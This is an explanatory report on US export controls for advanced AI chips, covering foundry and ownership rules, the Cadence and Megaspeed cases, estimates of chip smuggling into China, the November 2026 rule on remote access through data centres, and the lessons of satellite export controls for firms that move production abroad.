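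BIS's list of approved designers includes no companies from mainland China, so the one way left open is of little use to them, and they generally need a licence for each sale. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, describes TSMC's response, which came within a day. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a licence. It would generally offer those customers only its 28 and 40 nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

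The same report suggests that the old arrangement may have let significant chips through. TSMC had been allowed to check the computing power of certain Chinese designs and make those that fell outside the controls. A source with direct knowledge said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how the designers had obtained access, so these chips may have been legal.

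TSMC's staff must now also check a customer's parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The guidance covers orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as South-East Asia. These checks make sense because the new rule depends on knowing the designer's true parent. A company registered in Germany with no visible link to China can still use the transistor count. If a Chinese firm secretly controls that company, the foundry must find this out itself.

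### Ownership and the 50% rule

The Entity List poses a similar problem for every kind of seller, because BIS lists organisations by name and a listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name. Under the traditional "legally distinct" standard, the restrictions generally apply only to the organisations on the list. A seller may deal with an unlisted subsidiary but must look for signs that the goods will pass to the parent, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) explains.

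The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 replaced this judgement with a fixed ownership threshold. A company became subject to Entity List restrictions if listed organisations owned at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. BIS added the stakes together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was covered because the total was 55%. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest set applied.

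Restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C. The listed company's economic share of C is only a quarter, but under BIS's definition B counts as restricted because of its owner, and C because of B. A seller dealing with C would have to trace two layers of shareholders to find this out, possibly in countries where company registers are incomplete or closed.

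The rule reached foreign sellers too, because it applied to every transaction subject to the EAR. Skadden's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions* (2025) advised companies to recheck who ultimately owns their customers, suppliers and distributors. An analysis by Kharon, a firm that sells data for such checks, found that a rule of this kind would immediately cover thousands of additional subsidiaries, few of which appeared on any government list. Kharon has a commercial interest in that finding, but it is to be expected given how large companies organise themselves.

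BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the 50% test is therefore not in force, and sellers again look for warning signs.

While the suspension lasts, a listed company can lawfully buy through a subsidiary as long as the goods stay with the subsidiary, which is hard for an outsider to confirm. The 50% test would close that route, but it would do less to stop front companies, because one firm can place orders for another without having any shareholders in common. An owner could also avoid the test by reducing its stake to 49%. Foundries would still have needed to ask what Sophgo's chip was for, whoever owned the company.

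### Cadence and the trouble with software

Sellers of electronic design automation (EDA) software face the same questions with less information than makers of chipmaking tools have. A chipmaking tool can weigh many tonnes, and its manufacturer usually sends engineers to install and maintain it, so the manufacturer tends to know which building it is in. Customers download EDA software and receive a key that typically lets a fixed number of engineers use it through a server on the customer's premises. Someone in another city may be able to log in to that server. The seller does not normally see the chips its customers design.

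In the best-known case, the US Justice Department announced in July 2025 that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The company had sold design software, hardware and chip designs to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers that American officials believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions.

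For years, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. Some of the subsidiary's employees knew this, according to the Justice Department. A few months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Some of the technology later went to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

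Cadence's Chinese staff knew who the customer really was, which a foundry in TSMC's position does not, and they kept it from the people responsible for compliance. Better databases of company ownership would not have helped much, since the local sales team already understood the alias. The case is stronger evidence for independent checks on sales offices, whose staff lose income when they report a customer, than for better databases.

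Software gives the seller one advantage, because the seller can ask again who is using the program whenever a customer requests a new key, an update or technical help. The seller can also refuse to renew, as the American EDA companies had to do in China for a few weeks in 2025. But old versions may keep working until their keys expire, and a customer who has already finished a design can take the file to a foundry.

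### What checking costs an honest designer

The paperwork is trivial for a large company. When BIS extended the deadline for designers in April 2026, it expected 20 more approved designers and 385 more hours of work, or about 19 hours each. Small designers have more to lose from delay. An advanced chip takes months to manufacture, and an applicant's temporary status lasts only 180 days. If BIS takes more than 180 days to decide, the status could run out before the chips are ready to ship.

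Small designers also relied most on the transistor count. According to 이, small and medium-sized firms without approval were the main users of the two methods now closed to designers connected to the affected countries. For example, a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese investors might design a 16-nanometre television chip with five billion transistors. Before 19 November, its foundry could clear the chip by measuring it. Now the start-up needs approved or authorised status, or someone has to obtain a licence. The new licence requirement for Singapore exempts shipments to an American company's office there if the seller reports them.

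Foundries have little incentive to investigate small customers. A small customer brings in little revenue, while a mistake could cost the foundry twice the value of the sales and its good standing in Washington, so turning the customer away is often cheaper than investigating. TSMC's decision to halt a whole class of orders fits this pattern. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that the new controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, few of which have any use in training AI models.

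In Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, the former Commerce official Thea Kendler observed that the Affiliates Rule required new ownership checks even from firms outside sensitive industries and with no business in China. She doubted whether small and medium-sized companies could manage them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology firms, warned that American companies would be "chasing ownership records" while foreign rivals moved ahead. Kit Conklin, a former adviser to the House Select Committee on China, thought the rule gave companies clarity they needed and would stop some of the worst violators. Conklin now works for Exiger, which sells supply-chain screening, so he, like Hoefer, has a commercial stake in the rule.

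BIS estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year would reduce licence applications by 245, which suggests that few sales would lead to a formal application. The estimate leaves out most of the burden, which lies in the searches that sellers carry out before deciding that they need no licence.

The argument for accepting these burdens is that a single mistake can let many chips through. If Heim's estimate is right, one unlisted designer with one design obtained nearly three million dies. That justifies close scrutiny of large dies, chips with HBM and orders whose final packaging is unclear, but it is a weaker reason to scrutinise a small television chip as closely. BIS could have kept the transistor count for designers in the affected countries and set a much lower limit, such as five or ten billion. Some designers would then have tried to split their chips into more pieces, but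 joining many small dies into one fast processor requires advanced packaging, which a foundry or approved packaging company is well placed to notice. Companies can put such proposals to BIS until 19 January 2027, when the comment period on the November rule closes, according to Morrison Foerster.

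## How do barred buyers still get AI chips or their computing power?

A Chinese company barred from buying advanced Nvidia chips can still use them in two ways. The first is diversion, in which smugglers bring the chips into China. This has been illegal since the controls began. The second is remote access, in which the company rents time on chips in a foreign data centre and uses them over a network. Most such rentals were legal until November 2026, even for customers who could not legally buy the same chips.

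An inspector looking for diverted chips needs to know where they are. Rented chips are usually where the export papers say they should be, so the inspector has to find out who is using them.

### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so every estimate extrapolates from the cases that come to light. The most thorough estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. *Diversion and resale* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is the H200's predecessor, with the same processing speed and less memory.) The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

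Epoch AI estimated this number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

At the Chinese end of the trade, where selling controlled chips is not a crime, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of which might have sold anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who deal directly with smugglers, it reached a median estimate of 700,000. Its final estimate combines this result with the one from the export side, which gets more weight because some of its cases rest on indictments that give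 specific quantities.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a central estimate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A count of 200,000 detected chips would imply a total of 250,000 if 80% had been detected, or two million if only 10% had.

Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's.

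| Period | Earlier estimate, in H100 equivalents (90% range) | Epoch AI's estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on the CNAS method, so an error in that method would affect all three. CNAS (2025) also relied partly on data that its researchers called patchy and probably unreliable. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

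Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia. However, trade figures often differ between countries for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains controlled chips.

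### The main prosecutions

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so the low end of its estimate depends heavily on how they turn out. The larger case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed.

The US Justice Department accuses the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through an intermediary the indictment calls Company-1. Prosecutors say Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the diverted servers. It also notes that BIS had stopped shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so other large cases may be under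 investigation now.

Some smaller cases rest on more than an accusation. A plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, about 1% of the alleged Supermicro total. Epoch AI's list also includes about 1,600 H100s in a case against ALX Solutions and 400 older A100s in one involving a company called Janford Realtor. Charges have continued in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a case against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common number, the case would involve more than 7,000 chips.

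### What is known about Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Suspicion of large-scale diversion to China rests mainly on the difference of about 50,000. Some of these processors could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

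American authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its former chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month and that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

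On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for every item subject to American rules, and BIS expects to refuse applications. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that any had occurred. Such a risk is enough for a listing but would not support a conviction. Because the Affiliates Rule was still suspended, BIS had to name Megaspeed's affiliates one by one.

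Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count that investigators could verify would do more than anything published so far to show where the missing processors are.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the police had investigated the former chief executive and released her because they had no basis to prosecute. AsiaOne reports that Singapore is still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law. A sale can violate US export rules without being a crime in Singapore, where prosecutors may need something like a false statement to a supplier.

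### Inspectors and their limits

BIS has few people to look for missing chips. Its budget for the 2025 fiscal year was about $191 million, which covered controls on every kind of commercial product. It had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered South-East Asia and Australia. These officers carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to confirm that they still have an item and are using it as promised. BIS completes somewhat more than a thousand of these checks a year worldwide.

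Inspectors can see only what is in the building on the day they visit. Epoch AI's list of diversions includes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. The Megaspeed inspection in June 2025 did not settle the matter either, since investigators were still at work 17 months later.

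Inspectors also depend on help from other governments, which need help in return. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained of getting little help from the US Justice Department and the FBI with its investigations, especially in the Supermicro case, despite repeated requests.

### Chips that report where they are

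The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips carry a way to verify their location. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software to do this, which customers could choose to install.

The usual design measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

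Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,000 km

The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China. Its owner could make it look farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it look nearer. The chip also has to sign each answer with a secret key so that another machine can't reply in its place.

This would be a cheap way to decide which data centres to visit. It would not prove that a chip that does not respond is in China, because chips also fail or go offline, so someone would still have to investigate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that export controls assume diversion can be detected after a sale but do not themselves provide a way to detect it. The paper argues that hardware safeguards in general should aim to make tampering visible, since making it impossible is unrealistic.

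A location check also does not show who is using a chip. It would correctly show that a chip was in Malaysia even if the chip was training a model for a company in Beijing.

### Why was renting legal?

The EAR regulate the export of items. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there, and the company sends in a program and data and gets back a result. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly considered that a foreigner who used a program on an American server had not received an export, as long as he could not download the code and got no licence key or controlled technology.

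That reasoning did little harm when the rules did not restrict ordinary data-centre chips, but it left a large gap after October 2022. Even when suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary, or to its parent in China.

Data centres in South-East Asia could lawfully supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, Garekar writes. But operators had to screen customers against sanctions lists and could not support certain uses. BIS has now made assertions about the legal status of some earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, so the legality of those arrangements may be disputed.

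*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100 equivalents of American-designed AI chips from 2022 to 2025, of which about nine million were available to rent. The rentable chips amount to nearly 14 times Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips, but they were available to customers everywhere, so the Chinese share could be small.

When a Chinese company rents computing power abroad, the chips stay outside China. The building, electricity supply and technicians are in Malaysia, while the company keeps its engineers at home and brings back the trained model. For the US government, renting has an advantage over smuggling because it can make a foreign operator that wants more American chips end the service, whereas smuggled chips can run in China until they wear out.

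How much that advantage matters depends on how the customer uses the chips. A cut-off would immediately disrupt a company that answers millions of users' questions, because it needs computing power every day. But once a company has finished training a model, it can copy the file to China and keep it even if the contract is cancelled.

### The control on data centres

The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap, though it still controls chips and does not declare remote access an export. Suppliers need a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

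The control can also apply to chips that are already abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre bought chips for local customers and later turns them over to a Chinese customer, the change of use can require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the control, because the de minimis rule does not apply.

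A data centre anywhere can fall under the control if it serves customers headquartered in embargoed countries, as Stan (2026) correctly writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly reported that the restriction covers data centres located in those countries.

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which means the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832:

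12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can therefore devote up to 757 H200s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, to Chinese customers without reaching the limit. About 214 of Nvidia's newer B300s would be enough to reach it. The 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites would exceed the limit more than a hundred times over if each were as powerful as an H200.

A rough calculation shows what a customer could do just below the limit. Suppose it trains a model on 757 H200s in 16-bit arithmetic and gets 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable figure for large training runs:

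757 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 300,000 trillion operations per second

At that rate it would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". The threshold is therefore low enough that training a leading model at one site would be very slow. A site could still train smaller models, adapt existing ones and serve many users.

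An operator cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the work between its own buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which are networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. A Chinese company could still rent a smaller amount from each of several unrelated operators. Ansari describes this as a general weakness of customer checks in cloud computing, because no single provider sees the customer's total. Training one large model across separate providers would be awkward, but running a finished model on many small clusters is fairly easy.

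Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Some news reports, including Garekar's, took the 90 days to be a delay before the whole rule took effect. Under the rule, an operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off chips in another country, but it can refuse the operator the next generation of chips, and a commercial data centre without new chips soon loses customers.

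The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees are exempt. Data centres will have to distinguish this work from the training of other AI models, although both can use the same hardware. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The data centres' users were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when users are.

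### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule, aimed at diversion, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments.

| | Control on data centres | Licences for five countries |
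|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| What triggers it | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for customers headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed countries | Shipping an advanced AI chip or server to the country, or transferring it there |
| Main exception | Commercial recommendation systems | Companies headquartered in the United States, with monthly reports |
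| Time to adjust | 90 days for existing services | 30 days for some shipments already on their way |

Under the exclusion, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep equipping their data centres in Singapore while a local competitor waits for a licence, which Garekar describes as a two-tier market. There is a case for treating American companies differently, since BIS can inspect their records and prosecute their managers much more easily. But the Supermicro indictment is against employees of an American company, so having an American headquarters doesn't guarantee that chips won't be diverted. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to consider the control on data centres before renting a large cluster to ByteDance.

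The United States has been more lenient with the United Arab Emirates. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) let the country's government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence from July 2026, under an agreement on AI cooperation. How the United States treats a country depends on the dealings between them as well as the risk that chips will be diverted to barred buyers.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

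The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's attempt to deal with these problems worldwide. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps on chip imports for most other countries and a near-ban for embargoed ones. BIS abandoned it in May 2025, after industry and several allied governments protested.

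The rule stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months. It had restated some older requirements, including the one for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and some exporters wondered whether those had lapsed too, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the question by dating the subsidiary requirement to November 2023, so companies that had acted as if it had lapsed may have broken the law.

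The new, narrower approach replaces a ceiling for most of the world with licences for a few named countries and a worldwide limit tied to Chinese customers. Companies in unlisted countries have less paperwork, but smugglers have a reason to move there. BIS seems to expect this. Stan reports that the agency said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations.

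### How governments and companies have responded

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", and said it went against understandings the two countries had reached (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States went ahead on its own (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

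Singapore was more conciliatory. Two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with American officials. They also wanted to find a way to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips, which suggests they hope for an exemption or an easier licence. Their statement, quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), added that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to get around other countries' laws. Malaysia has stepped up its own investigations of chip smuggling. Public reactions to the rule from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have drawn much less attention.

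Data-centre operators now have to trace their customers' direct and indirect owners, much as foundries do, and a front company can deceive them in the same way. Industry will respond formally in comments to BIS, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus on the level of the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm also suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. Otherwise, if an operator has several sites on one network, a few hundred chips at each may together trigger a licence requirement for all of them.

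## When does an export control give a firm reason to move abroad?

Buyers can get around an export control by smuggling or renting. A seller that loses business because of the control may also be able to avoid it lawfully, by making the product in a country where the rule does not apply. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much of the lost business the firm would win back and how much the move would cost.

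### The firm's calculation

Suppose a government partly closes a foreign market to its own companies. The profit that one of them could recover each year by moving production is:

Gain per year = sales to the controlled market × profit margin × (share barred if made at home − share still barred if made abroad)

"Sales" here means what the firm would sell without the control. The gains arrive over several years, and the firm discounts later gains by a yearly percentage because a dollar next year is worth less to it than a dollar today. The firm moves if the discounted total exceeds the cost of moving.

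The numbers in this example are invented. A toolmaker could sell $1 billion of machines a year to China at a 30% margin, but a new rule bars half of those sales if it builds the machines at home. A factory abroad would cost $400 million. The firm looks five years ahead and discounts at 10% a year. If the rule leaves foreign-made machines alone, the gain is:

$1 billion × 30% × (50% − 0%) = $150 million a year

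At a 10% discount rate, $1 a year for five years is worth about $3.79 today, so the total gain is about $569 million and the firm moves.

Now suppose the government also covers machines made abroad with its country's technology, so that 40% of the sales stay barred after the move:

$1 billion × 30% × (50% − 40%) = $30 million a year

That gain comes to about $114 million over five years, which is too little to justify moving. With these figures, moving is no longer profitable if the control still bars about 15% of the sales after the firm moves, so a government can remove the motive without blocking the sale of every foreign-made machine. The cost of moving matters just as much. A firm that already owns a half-empty plant in Malaysia might spend only $50 million on the move, and the $114 million gain would then justify it.

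### Place, technology and shared rules

The last term in the formula, the share still barred abroad, depends on what makes a product subject to the rule. If the rule applies only to products made in the country, the term is close to zero and the firm has good reason to move its factory abroad. If it does, the government loses the factory and can no longer control the exports.

A firm gains little by moving its factory if the rule applies to anything that contains American parts or depends on American technology, as the foreign direct product rule does. Its foreign customers and competitors, however, now have a reason to "design out" American inputs, which means replacing them so that the product escapes the rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a foreign manufacturer would lose $100 million of yearly sales at a 20% margin because its product contains a controlled American part.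 Over five years, it could spend up to $76 million on a redesign and still profit. The part's price hardly affects that limit, so a component worth a few thousand dollars can justify a very expensive substitute.

If all the supplying countries adopt the same export control, it gives a firm no reason to move abroad or switch parts suppliers, because the same sales are barred either way. The buyer then has to build its own version or go without. A shared control therefore encourages the buyer's own industry most, because that industry has no foreign competitors for the barred products.

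Andre Barbe and Will Hunt made a version of this argument about chipmaking tools in a 2022 policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They warned that conventional controls by one country usually don't stop its firms from shipping from their overseas plants. They wrote that rules covering foreign-made products can stop this in the short run, but encourage companies to design out that country's technology in the long run. They recommended that a small group of allied governments act together.

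### Uncertainty and other motives

A firm that builds a factory abroad to avoid an export control risks the government extending the control to that factory. In the invented example, moving is no longer worthwhile if the firm sees more than about a 37% chance that this will happen by the time the factory opens, leaving 40% of the sales barred. BIS extended its controls on chipmaking tools in this way in December 2024. A record of such extensions discourages relocation, because firms learn that moving abroad may not exempt them for long.

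American suppliers can lose orders that no rule bars if customers are unsure about future export controls. A foreign manufacturer designing a product it will sell for ten years, for example, may avoid an American part that needs no licence today because it fears the part will need one later.

The formula also leaves out other reasons firms move abroad. Barbe and Hunt list skilled workers, nearness to customers, foreign subsidies and factories that came with the purchase of another company. A plant that opens abroad after a new control is therefore weak evidence that the control caused the move. The formula treats a sale as either barred or allowed, but a customer may give up because a licence takes too long. It also omits the risk of angering the home government, which buys from many of these firms, subsidises some and can punish a company it thinks is evading the rules.

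### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

The best-documented case is that of commercial communications satellites. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), Emily Benson and William Reinsch, who ran American export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, present it as a warning for the chip industry. They write that the American share of the satellite market fell from 75% to 25% in a few years.

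The US State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the EAR. In 1996 the government moved commercial satellites from ITAR to the EAR. But engineers from two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the failure of a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, and members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would improve China's missiles. Congress put satellites back under ITAR starting in 1999.

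ITAR has no 25% threshold. A foreign-made product that contains any ITAR-controlled item comes under ITAR, according to the law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*. An American company therefore could not avoid ITAR by assembling the same parts in France, but a French company could if it found parts that ITAR didn't cover. If the argument about technology-based rules is right, the 1999 change should have led many companies to design out controlled parts and few to relocate.

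For its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 organisations, of which 995 had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012. It asked which of eight harmful effects they had experienced, and 514 named at least one.

| Reported effect of export controls | Organisations |
|---|---|
| They avoided exporting products under ITAR | 336 |
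| Foreign organisations designed out or avoided American products | 257 |
| Foreign organisations offered "ITAR-free" products | 223 |
| New foreign competitors or product lines appeared | 128 |
| They moved production or research abroad | 19 |

Relocation was the least common effect, and the Bureau of Industry and Security thought this might be because it is so expensive. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reproduces a table from the survey that puts the number at 23. The survey counted organisations and not the size of what they moved, so it could miss a few large departures. One very large company served all its customers outside the United States from a factory in France, because it found selling space products from America nearly impossible. Respondents who reported design-out were also describing other people's motives, and a company that has lost a contract may prefer to blame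 the rules.

But accounts from foreign buyers support the same conclusion. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite components, told the trade magazine Via Satellite that it used to buy a lot of American material but had cut back because licences took too long (*ITAR*, 2008). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) describes a European redesign of a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a spacecraft is pointing. The new version had no American components and used French ones to detect and correct errors in its data. American suppliers described cases to BIS in which European customers asked local firms to develop equivalents, and those firms then sold them in the United States as well, with the advantage of a larger total market.

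Licence refusals explain little of this. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the State Department had denied fewer than 1% of ITAR licence applications from 2003 to 2006, yet companies blamed ITAR, mainly its delays, for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over those years. The "share barred" in the formula therefore has to include customers who will not wait. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* gives two examples. Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003 instead of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that American export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada, tired of the paperwork, also chose Astrium.

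### How much did the rules cost American satellite makers?

The size of the decline depends on the measure. *A Strangled Industry* (Mowry, 2000) used new contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. The Air Force Research Laboratory used revenue and launches.

| Measure of the American share | Before the change | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
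| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) | Mowry |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |

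None of these shares falls to the 25% that Reinsch and Benson cite. The last row is probably the fairest comparison over several years. Large networks of small American-made satellites, such as the 88 that Iridium launched between 1997 and 1999, inflated the earlier American share of all launches. Mowry's contract figures reflect the rules sooner than launches could, but they cover only seven months, so a few orders can swing them.

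Hoffner, writing for CSIS, argues that people have exaggerated the effect of ITAR. Companies record satellite revenue in the year of launch, typically three years or more after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The fall in the early 2000s coincided with the collapse of the telecommunications boom, in which Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt. By 2013, with satellites still under ITAR, the American share of revenue had climbed to 69%, higher than before the change.

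The recovery is the strongest evidence against the simple account, because the share should not have recovered under the same rules if foreign customers had permanently designed out American satellites. The rules may still have done harm, since the share might have been higher without them, as Hoffner accepts. Estimates of the loss vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, put it at $21 billion of satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. That is more than three times the yearly loss that companies reported to the government for 2003 to 2006, even though the government's survey covered all space products.

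Europe had reasons besides export controls to replace American suppliers. When the US government asked American companies what made their foreign rivals competitive, their most common write-in answer was a "buy European" preference. The European Space Agency paid for the development of some competing products, partly to avoid ITAR and partly to build up European industry. According to The Space Review, the French state owned part of Alcatel, whose share of the market rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

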